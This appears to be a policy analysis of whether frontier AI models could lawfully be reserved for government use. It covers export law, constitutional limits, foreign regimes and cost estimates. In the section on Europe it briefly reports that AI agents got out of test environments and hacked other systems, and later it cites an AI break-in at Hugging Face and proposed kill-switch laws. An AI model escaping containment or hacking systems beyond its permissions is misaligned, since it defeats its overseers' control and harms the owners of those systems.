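| Frontier AI in 2026 | Advanced chips, for training and for running models at scale | Low for the weights, very high to train an equivalent | Very broad | Companies |

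AI most resembles encryption because it is software with uses in almost every business, and private researchers do most of the leading work. For example, the government learned of the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 from Anthropic and OpenAI. The resemblance suggests that a restriction could delay foreign users while weakening the products available at home. Estimates of its cost would probably vary widely and come mostly from companies with an interest in the answer.

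AI models differ from encryption in the harm they can do to others. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, although it can hide a criminal's messages. A model that writes working attacks can directly hurt people who have never used it, so the committee's judgement in favour of wide use of encryption does not automatically apply. A hosted model is also easier to control because its provider can cut off access, while an exporter of encryption software could not recall a copy it had sold.

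Nuclear energy, which Microsoft uses as its template, is a better guide to controlling chips than to controlling AI models. Inspectors can count chips much as they count the machinery for enriching uranium. But a thief can copy a model's weights without reducing what the owner has, as stealing plutonium would, so the owner may not notice. The thief can then make as many more copies as he likes, whereas a plutonium thief has only the amount he took. In 1946 the government also owned the laboratories and the material already, and there was no civilian industry to shut down. A similar law today would have to take frontier AI away from the companies that invented it and the customers who use it.

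A single operator could give the public a weaker GPS service and restore the full one overnight, as the developer of a hosted model can. But GPS was much easier to restrict, because no rival satellite system offered civilians a full alternative in 2000, and Russia did not complete its 24-satellite system until 2010. The Pentagon could also lift the restriction fairly safely, because better positioning gave most civilians little new power to hurt anyone.

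EternalBlue is the closest precedent for the theft of a hacking capability that an agency has kept to itself. A stolen model could be harder to deal with than a stolen exploit. Microsoft's patch closed the flaw on every computer that installed it, but a thief with a copy of a model could use it to look for new flaws.

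## Could a state-only regime be enacted and survive in court?

No American statute gives the government the power to take a private company's AI model off the market and reserve it for agencies. Existing laws let officials restrict exports, require companies to fill defence orders first and keep some kinds of information secret. Congress could grant the missing power, and a narrow, carefully written law would have a good chance in court. But a licensing system would be easier to defend than a government monopoly, and most proposals now before Congress would limit companies rather than create a monopoly.

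### Export controls

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. The first, Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gives the second ground some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the letter covered every foreigner in the world, which has no precedent.

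Both grounds also require an export, and it is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as one. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions are still on its website.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a "deemed export" to a foreigner inside the United States requires the release of technology or source code, and someone who uses Fable 5 never sees the weights or the code. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

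*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the department has a stronger legal case for controlling the weights themselves. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign engineers and hardly any customers. The paper also considers whether a model's answer could itself be controlled technology, for example if it helped somebody build a hacking tool. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if the model's safeguards didn't work, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they did.

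Congress has considered giving the department the missing power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let officials regulate a foreigner's remote use of a controlled item if that use could seriously threaten national security. Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting American chips. Its sponsor called remote access a "major loophole" in existing law during the debate, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That statement makes it harder for the department to argue that it already had the power.

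The Senate version is narrower, covering only rented cloud infrastructure and users connected to listed countries such as China, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. It might not apply to chatbots. The legislation was still pending in late June and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

Even the House version could not create state-only access because it applies only to foreigners. American banks and American criminals could both keep using the model.

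Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for lawyers and is an Anthropic customer, sued the government over the June order on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion employs developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. Legion argues that the order went beyond what the export statutes allow and that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model. It also argues that the models count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from the President's emergency sanctions powers.

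The department withdrew its controls a week later, so a judge could decide there is nothing left to rule on. Legion could answer that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them. No ruling is publicly known. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated with the government instead of suing over the controls, as HSF Kramer notes.

The 2018 Act also makes such cases hard to win because it exempts export decisions from the usual requirement of public comment and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court. A challenger therefore has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

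### Supply and secrecy laws

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that a generous reading of the Defense Production Act of 1950 might let officials make cloud companies serve vetted customers first. But the paper points out that Congress meant the Act to secure supplies for defence, not to keep products away from everyone else. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Advanced chips might qualify, but model weights almost certainly wouldn't, because anyone who has them can copy them.

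The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is even less useful. If a defence agency objects to the publication of a patent application, the patent office can order the applicant to keep the invention secret for a year, and can renew the order. The applicant can claim compensation. Several thousand orders are in force. An order might cover a new chip design or training method, but a developer that wants to keep its weights secret has no reason to describe them in a patent application.

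The "born secret" rule on nuclear data applies even to information in private hands. It would probably already cover a model's answer if the model worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb. It wouldn't cover the same model's ability to break into computers, so Congress would have to write an equivalent rule for AI. Only one court has directly tested the nuclear rule against freedom of speech. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and the Supreme Court never considered it.

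One route to state-only access requires little beyond a budget. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. An agency could therefore pay a developer to train a hacking model and then classify the result. But the agency could not classify a model that the company had trained for its own business, and it could not stop the company from building a model similar to the classified one for other customers unless it had paid for exclusivity in the contract.

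### What the Constitution would allow

A new statute would have to state clearly what powers it grants. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that officials would need explicit authority to stop a developer from publishing weights, to restrict hosted access or to classify research. A president can't act alone either. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman needed authority from Congress to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

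The First Amendment's protection of speech makes some parts of AI harder to restrict than others. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect research papers and readable training code more strongly than weights. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not extend this protection to object code. Weights are more like object code, since they are machine instructions that people can't read. The Bernstein decision isn't binding, though, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

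Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect a model's answers as the user's speech, much as they protect what someone writes with any other tool. The First Amendment also covers the right to receive information, so customers as well as developers could object to losing a model.

If courts treat access to a model as speech, a licensing system has a good chance of surviving. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. An outright ban on publication faces a much harder test under the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which requires the government to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A judge would be more likely to treat state-only access as a ban, because a bank, for example, could never qualify for access, while under a licensing law it could apply and appeal.

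In September 2025, Mark and Scher could say that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. The government would now have more evidence, at least on hacking and code-breaking. Courts also sometimes accept a less immediate danger. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. On these precedents, a rule that restricted only a frontier model's ability to write attacks could well survive, but one that took away the whole model, including its help with essays and tax returns, would be much harder to defend.

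The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property, so an agency that took a copy of a company's weights and used them would probably owe compensation. But the government may owe nothing if it only forbids the company from selling its model. In 1979 the Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, partly because the owners could still keep the objects, even though they lost the most profitable use of them. An AI developer would argue that it invested billions expecting to sell its model, and that the model is worthless if it can't be sold. Courts weigh such claims case by case, so the outcome would be uncertain.

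Due process is a smaller problem for a well-designed law. A company is generally entitled to know the case against it and to answer it, though in an emergency the hearing can come after the government acts. The June letter hardly explained the case. Mark and Scher advise Congress to make clear to both sides what a developer is entitled to and from what point.

The normal rulemaking procedure would be slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version 90 more. New frontier models would probably appear before a rule about the current ones took effect. Congress could exempt AI from some of these steps, and existing exceptions for military matters and emergencies might apply.

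Much would also depend on how far judges trusted the government's account of the danger. Judges have differed widely on this in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which excluded the company's products as a "supply chain risk". In August a California judge found the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge wrote that invoking national security without substance is "not a blank check" (Dent, 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. That dispute is about which products the government itself uses, and a court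 might defer less when the government takes products away from others. But any appeal in Legion's case would also go to the D.C. Circuit.

### Europe and China

The European Union has clearer powers than the United States. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the AI Act exempts research.

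These powers let the Commission take a dangerous model off the market, but not reserve it for governments. However, the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so in principle a member state's army could keep using a military version of a model that European companies could no longer buy.

China has broad powers over its developers, but is not publicly known to have reserved a frontier model for the state. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must control its political content. If their services could influence public opinion, they must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't cover organisations that build models without offering them to the public in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to help the intelligence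 services, so the state may be able to get access to a model without denying it to others. China also requires companies to get permission to export certain technologies, and could add model weights to the list. Yet Moonshot was free to publish the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### Support for limits and support for a monopoly

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was moving too fast, and only 8 percent said it was moving too slowly. But in a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. None of these questions was about whether only government agencies should have the strongest models, so the polls can't show support for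 that.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and several want strict limits on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence to top the agenda "on day one", Wilkins reports. The permit system in the Ban Superintelligence Act has prominent backers on the left of the party, but it isn't clear whether moderates will support it. President Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Athena Smith writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

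The bills with support from both parties are more modest. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, is a sponsor of the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. He argued for a kill switch in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), citing the break-in at Hugging Face. After the same incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. These measures would restrict developers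 without giving government agencies exclusive use of the systems.

The large developers disagree about how much control they would accept. Microsoft wants compulsory testing, while OpenAI accepted the staged release of GPT-5.6 only as a temporary step. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. All three could accept some form of government review because they could still sell a model that passed, whereas under state-only access they would lose every customer except governments.

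On the free-market right, Londono (2026) objects in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain, and doubts that locking models away will work. On the left, the Center for American Progress objects to licensing through pressure instead of law. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began when the company refused to allow fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. People who took Anthropic's side have reason to oppose a law that would make government agencies the only users of the strongest models.

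### Which regimes need a new law

In the short term, officials can go further than the law clearly allows. Anthropic shut off its models within hours of the June letter, and a court ruling on the order would have taken much longer. But a permanent regime would give developers and customers time to sue and a strong financial reason to do so. The table lists what each regime would need from Congress to last.

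| Regime | What existing US law allows | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Developers can generally publish | A power to forbid publication |
| General release | Developers choose which uses to block | Compulsory tests or safeguards |
| Trusted access | Developers choose their users, and officials can make requests | A duty to vet users |
| Licensed bodies | Perhaps export licences for foreign users, though doubtful for hosted models | Licensing for American users, with published standards and appeals |
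| State-only access | Classified models that agencies commission for themselves | A power to withdraw a company's own model from everyone else |
| State-only development | A government project alongside private ones; claiming most of the chips would be legally risky | A ban on private training above a set level |
| Ban that binds governments too | The President can order federal agencies to stop their own work | A ban on companies and agencies, plus treaties to bind other countries |

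## Who would pay to build frontier AI without customers?

A law that barred private customers from using frontier models would remove much of the money that pays for them. Taxpayers could replace it. On rough assumptions, one government project that kept up with today's leading developers would cost the United States $27 billion to $109 billion a year. If Congress didn't pay, development would slow, which some supporters of restriction would welcome.

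### How developers pay now

The best evidence about a single developer is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its November stock-market listing. Citing the filing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. Its operating costs in the later quarter were $17.5 billion, so customers paid for about 97 percent of them.

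Most of that money goes on computing. The investment-research firm Sacra, in its profile *Anthropic*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion in the third quarter. They came to $18.8 billion over the first nine months of the year, more than four times as much as in the same months of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had also raised $141 billion from investors, but still had $131 billion of it in October.

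OpenAI depends on investors far more. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Customers therefore paid for less than half of OpenAI's costs, which were about $23.5 billion including that share pay.

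Investors cover the rest because they expect much larger sales later, and those expectations can change quickly. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

Developers also save money by using the same data centres for training and for serving customers. A chip can answer customers' questions during the day and run experiments at night. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to chips across several cloud companies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer without customers would have to pay for idle machines or buy fewer of them. The published accounts don't separate training from serving, so outsiders can't say exactly what training alone costs.

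### What the state would have to cover

The yearly bill for a state that wanted frontier models without ordinary customers would be:

public cost = training compute + running costs + staff + security − any revenue the state still allows

Developing a frontier model takes much more computing than its final training run. In mid-2025 the largest known run was for xAI's Grok 3, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁶ operations. On Nvidia's H100 chips, rented at $2 an hour and working at 40 percent of their capacity, a run of that size would cost about $550 million. A run ten times larger would cost $5.5 billion at the same prices. Developers also test many ideas before they commit to a big run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of released models.

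Running costs cover the computing that government users would use. Security covers isolated sites, vetting and monitoring of the models, and is the hardest item to price. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which favours a well-protected national effort, asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. If that is even partly true, a state that took over an existing laboratory would first have to pay to secure it.

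The table applies the formula to three cases. The figures are illustrations, and a reader who dislikes an assumption can change it.

The first case is a single government project. The low estimate for training compute is $20 billion, about half of Anthropic's current yearly rate of compute spending, on the guess that the other half serves customers. The high estimate is $70 billion, because Sacra reports that Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027. The low estimate for running costs is based on one million officials each using $2,000 of computing a year, and the high estimate is based on three million each using $5,000.

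Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The low estimate for staff costs is $2.5 billion, based on 5,000 people at an average of $500,000 each, including overheads. The high estimate is $10 billion, roughly what OpenAI's share awards alone cost in a year at the latest rate. Security is estimated at 10 percent of training compute in the low case and 20 percent in the high case. The higher figure is about how much compute OpenAI's monitoring uses relative to the work it monitors.

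In the second case, the government pays three licensed firms to train separate models, with a 10 percent fee on top of their costs.

In the third case, Anthropic and OpenAI are allowed to sell older models but not their newest. At third-quarter rates, the two companies together take in $108 billion a year and spend $164 billion. The low estimate assumes they lose a quarter of their revenue and investors keep covering today's losses, while the high estimate assumes they lose three quarters and investors stop covering those losses. For each dollar of sales they lose, the companies spend 40 cents less, mostly on computing that customers would have used.

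| Yearly cost in billions of dollars | One government project | Three licensed firms | Newest models off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 20–70 | 60–210 | In the firms' accounts |
| Serving officials | 2–15 | 2–15 | 2–15 |
| Staff | 2.5–10 | 7.5–30 | In the firms' accounts |
| Security | 2–14 | 6–42 | In the firms' accounts |
| Contractors' fee | None | 7.5–30 | None |
| Lost sales, minus savings | None | None | 16–49 |
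| Losses that investors stop covering | None | None | 0–56 |
| Public cost, rounded | 27–109 | 83–327 | 18–120 |

A government might still choose three firms over one project, since a second developer is useful if the first has an accident or pursues a bad idea. It could split one project's budget among them, but each would have a third of the compute and would probably fall behind. The cheapest way to keep several firms going is to let them sell to vetted banks, hospitals and security companies, whose payments would reduce the government's costs. This is a financial argument for giving licensed bodies access, rather than only the state.

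In the third case the high estimate is more than six times the low one, because the cost depends on how much customers will pay for the second-best models. Sacra lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), Opus 5.5 at $4 and Sonnet 5.5 at $2. A developer that had to take its most expensive model off the market would lose that premium and have to compete with open-weight models like Kimi K3. Prices are already falling. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to the company's filing. But if the permitted models were only a few months old, many customers might barely notice the difference.

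Anthropic's total costs would be a poor guide to what a government project would spend, because they include a sales cost that a state laboratory with no customers would not have. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as revenue, then records those companies' share as a sales and marketing cost.

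The figures in the table all cover one year at roughly today's scale. If frontier developers elsewhere kept increasing their spending as Anthropic has, a government that kept its budget flat would soon own a model behind the frontier.

### The Manhattan Project and the federal budget

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) ask what the United States could buy if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on its most famous research programmes. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA's spending peaked at about 0.8 percent during the Apollo programme, equivalent to $244 billion.

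They calculate that three years of spending at the Apollo rate would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. As a check, they estimate that if past trends continued, the United States would own AI chips equivalent to 27 million H100s, which could do about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in the same time. They conclude that a national project could manage 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, around 500 times the training compute of Grok 3. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but a gas-fired supply of that size might cost only about $8 billion to build.

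Some of the obstacles Berg and Ho mention are hard to remove with money, such as the time researchers need for trial runs before a very large one. A sudden government order could also push up the price of chips, and buying in a hurry can be expensive. Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute it reserves years ahead. But a strict state-only rule would stop American developers from buying chips to serve customers with new models, which might make chips cheaper for the government unless foreign buyers took them.

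Berg and Ho describe a much larger project than the one in the table, because they want to know how far ahead a government could get. A state that only wanted to keep pace could spend less than the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

Even that would be a lot for the federal research and development budget, which is roughly $200 billion a year, about half of it for defence. The low estimate for one project is about three times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research. The high estimate is more than half of all federal research spending. The defence budget, at around $1 trillion a year, is closer to the size needed. One project would take between 3 and 11 percent of it, and three contracted firms at the high estimate would take about a third.

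Congress also decides most spending one year at a time, and often late. Frontier developers reserve compute many years ahead because it is cheaper. A government project would need authority to sign similar contracts, which is why the US-China Commission asked Congress to grant that authority.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend roughly $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to company plans that Fortune reported in October. This figure often comes up in the debate, and it is six times the figure for Berg and Ho's Manhattan Project. It is better treated as a loose upper bound on what a state would have to replace. Much of the money builds data centres for customers whom a state-only regime wouldn't have. Some of it has little to do with frontier AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and Meta needs computers to select content for its users. The four companies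 also duplicate one another's work, and their buildings and chips will last for several years.

The $740 billion leaves out the companies' salaries and most of their running costs. But adding the AI developers' computing bills to it would count some money twice, because Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its rent helps to pay for the data centres they build.

### Data centres without users

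Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*, notes that many of its computing contracts cannot be cancelled or require payment regardless of use. Anthropic's customers have not made comparable commitments to it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could put huge pressure on its profit margins if demand slowed, and a rule restricting its most powerful systems to governments could remove most of that demand in a day.

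Anthropic's suppliers would share the loss. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in the company and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Both also rent computers to Anthropic and use its models, so a ban on private customers would hurt them as investors, suppliers and users. SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute by 2029, according to Forlini.

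The data centres would still have some value. Their owners could use the chips to run older models or rent them to scientists, and the government could take over some of the leases for its own project. Taking over leases would save the developers from bankruptcy and get the state the machines it needs quickly. But the project would probably need only a fraction of what the companies have ordered, and chips lose value fast as better ones appear.

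Shareholders would suffer much sooner. Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and on the first morning investors briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Few of them can have paid that price expecting the company to sell only to government agencies.

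Adding a fall in share prices to the public cost would be a mistake. A share price is mainly an estimate of future profits, so the shareholders' loss is the lost business measured in another way. The loss would become a public cost only if a court ordered the government to pay compensation or the government rescued a failing company.

But a crash would make it harder for developers to raise money, including those whose models stayed below the threshold. Investors would wonder whether the next secretary or Congress might lower the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons AI's growth might depart from its trend, and a state-only law would involve both.

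### Hiring at government pay

Most American civil servants can't earn a basic salary above about $200,000. OpenAI awarded its staff $2.6 billion in shares in one quarter. A project that relied on ordinary government pay would lose many researchers, who could go to foreign laboratories or leave the field.

There are ways around this. The contractors that run national laboratories can pay more than the civil service does. If state-only access destroyed the value of AI companies' shares, the government would also face less competition for staff, at least inside the United States. These people also care about more than money. Anthropic tells investors that many of its employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they thought the company was betraying it. Some of them might prefer a public project, but others would refuse to build models for intelligence agencies.

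Citizenship may be a harder hiring problem to solve than pay. Secret work generally requires a security clearance, which the government normally gives only to citizens. The Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign engineers from its June restriction after two weeks, but a classified project would have to exempt foreign engineers permanently or do without them.

### If slower development is the aim

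For people who think frontier AI is moving too fast, a shortage of money is an advantage. If Congress reserved the strongest models for the government and then declined to pay for new ones, companies would have much less reason to train them. The government would spend almost nothing beyond the cost of running and guarding existing models. On this view, it should not spend the billions in the table because doing so would continue the race. Some people who want a ban on superintelligence might accept that arrangement.

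Losing customers might slow frontier development only gradually at first. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover more than two years of costs at the third-quarter rate. Its directors would have little reason to spend this on models they couldn't sell, but they could keep training in the hope that a court or a new Congress would lift the restriction. Revenue also pays for monitoring and security, which a company short of money might cut before research.

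Foreign developers would still have customers, and once they sold similar models, an agency would gain little from exclusive use of an ageing American one. Officials who valued the capability enough to reserve it would then ask for money to replace the model, and they would probably get the money. Congress might still prefer to control the pace of development through a yearly funding vote rather than leave it to investors, but that vote could speed up development as easily as slow it down.

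## What would the people and countries shut out lose?

Someone who loses the newest AI model can usually go back to the one before it. A restriction therefore costs users only the difference between the restricted model and the best one they may still use, for as long as it lasts:

loss = value of use × extra value of the newer model × duration

On this measure, ordinary users lost very little from the two American restrictions of June 2026, but they would lose far more from a restriction lasting years. The formula also gives much higher losses for people who defend computer systems, because the newest models are much better than older ones at finding software flaws.

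### What AI is worth to its users

Most people pay nothing for AI, so sales figures miss most of its value to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026, asking each whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for one of seven randomly assigned amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each price, the researchers estimated that users would want an average of $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July. All of the growth came from new users, and the value per user fell slightly.

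The median user would have accepted about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. The estimate may be too low for them, because 12 percent of people refused even $500 and the method ignores any value above that. But it may be too high overall, because nobody in the survey had to give anything up and the survey probably reached unusually keen users. A quarter of respondents had access to a paid subscription, while *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found in the card records of 174 million consumers that only 2.9 percent were paying any of four large AI providers in April. Employer-paid subscriptions explain some of this difference.

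Nobody has directly measured the extra value of a newer model. Egan and colleagues find that consumers see the main AI services as increasingly close substitutes, and that more than half of each provider's subscribers leave within a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The most common uses in their survey were finding information, getting practical advice and writing, which slightly older models also do well. This suggests that the extra value is small for most people. However, customers switch providers more often around major model releases, so some do care about having the best. Anthropic can also charge two and a half times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5, presumably because Fable is worth it for hard problems.

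### The cost of the June restrictions

The table applies the formula to the suspension of Fable 5 and the limited preview of GPT-5.6. It assumes the newest model adds 2 to 10 percent to the value of a provider's service, which is a guess.

The table's consumer figures are based on the $183 billion a year and the share of users in the March survey who used each service (18.7 percent for Claude and 81.4 percent for ChatGPT). Its business figures are based on the assumption that AI is worth twice what businesses pay for it. Egan and colleagues report that consumers provide about 20 percent of Anthropic's revenue and provided about 60 percent of OpenAI's at the start of 2026. The table counts the rest of each company's third-quarter revenue as business spending, which probably overstates June's business spending.

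| | Fable 5 suspension | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 19 days | 13 days |
| Yearly value to American consumers | $34 billion | $149 billion |
| Consumers' loss | $36–178 million | $106–531 million |
| Yearly value to businesses worldwide | $109 billion | $32 billion |
| Businesses' loss | $113–566 million | $23–114 million |
| Total, rounded | $150–740 million | $130–650 million |

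American consumers get about $500 million of value from AI every day, so each restriction cost them roughly as much as losing all of that value for six hours to a day and a half. People could still use other Claude models and every competing service during the 19 days without Fable, so it would be wrong to apply the full $183 billion a year to that period. Doing so would give a loss of $9.5 billion, more than 50 times the high estimate for consumers.

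The formula leaves out the disruption of suddenly losing a tool. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses which had built Anthropic's models into their work had to stop mid-task, and that customers usually had no claim under their contracts. Customers who used the models through the large cloud platforms also lost access. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it heavily. GPT-5.6 caused no such disruption because most customers had not yet had access to it.

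### If the gap widens for years

A long restriction costs much more if it sets a permanent ceiling. Suppose that the public could use nothing better than the models of December 2026, and that each further year of progress would have added 10 percent to the value consumers get from AI. During the first year the gap would grow from nothing to 10 percent, averaging 5 percent, and consumers would lose about $9 billion. In the fifth year the gap would average 45 percent and the loss would be $82 billion. The total rises with the square of the time:

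total loss = ½ × yearly growth of the gap × value of use × years²

The loss over five years comes to $229 billion, 25 times the loss in the first year. A rule that delayed every new model by 30 days would cost far less, about $1.5 billion a year, because the public would never be more than a month behind.

People would lose less under the ceiling if they could turn to foreign models that kept improving. That would depend on a separate decision about whether to allow those models. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials defending access to them, Woodward and Rogoyski report. If Congress restricted the best American models and also banned Chinese ones, American users would have no way to narrow the gap between the models they could use and the restricted ones.

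Over several years, the effect on business productivity could matter more than the effect on people who use chatbots. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) projects that AI will make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035 and nearly 3 percent larger by 2055. According to *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), the projection assumes that current tools save about 25 percent of labour costs where they apply, and that better systems could raise this to 40 percent. On those assumptions, about three-eighths of the eventual saving depends on systems better than those of 2025. A ceiling on the systems businesses can use would put much of that share at risk, but they would keep the savings from current tools.

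Other forecasts of extra productivity growth range from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of at most 0.07 percentage points a year to Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points, according to a comparison from Ivey Business School. If a restriction gave up a tenth of the gain, the loss would be trivial on the first forecast and very large on the second.

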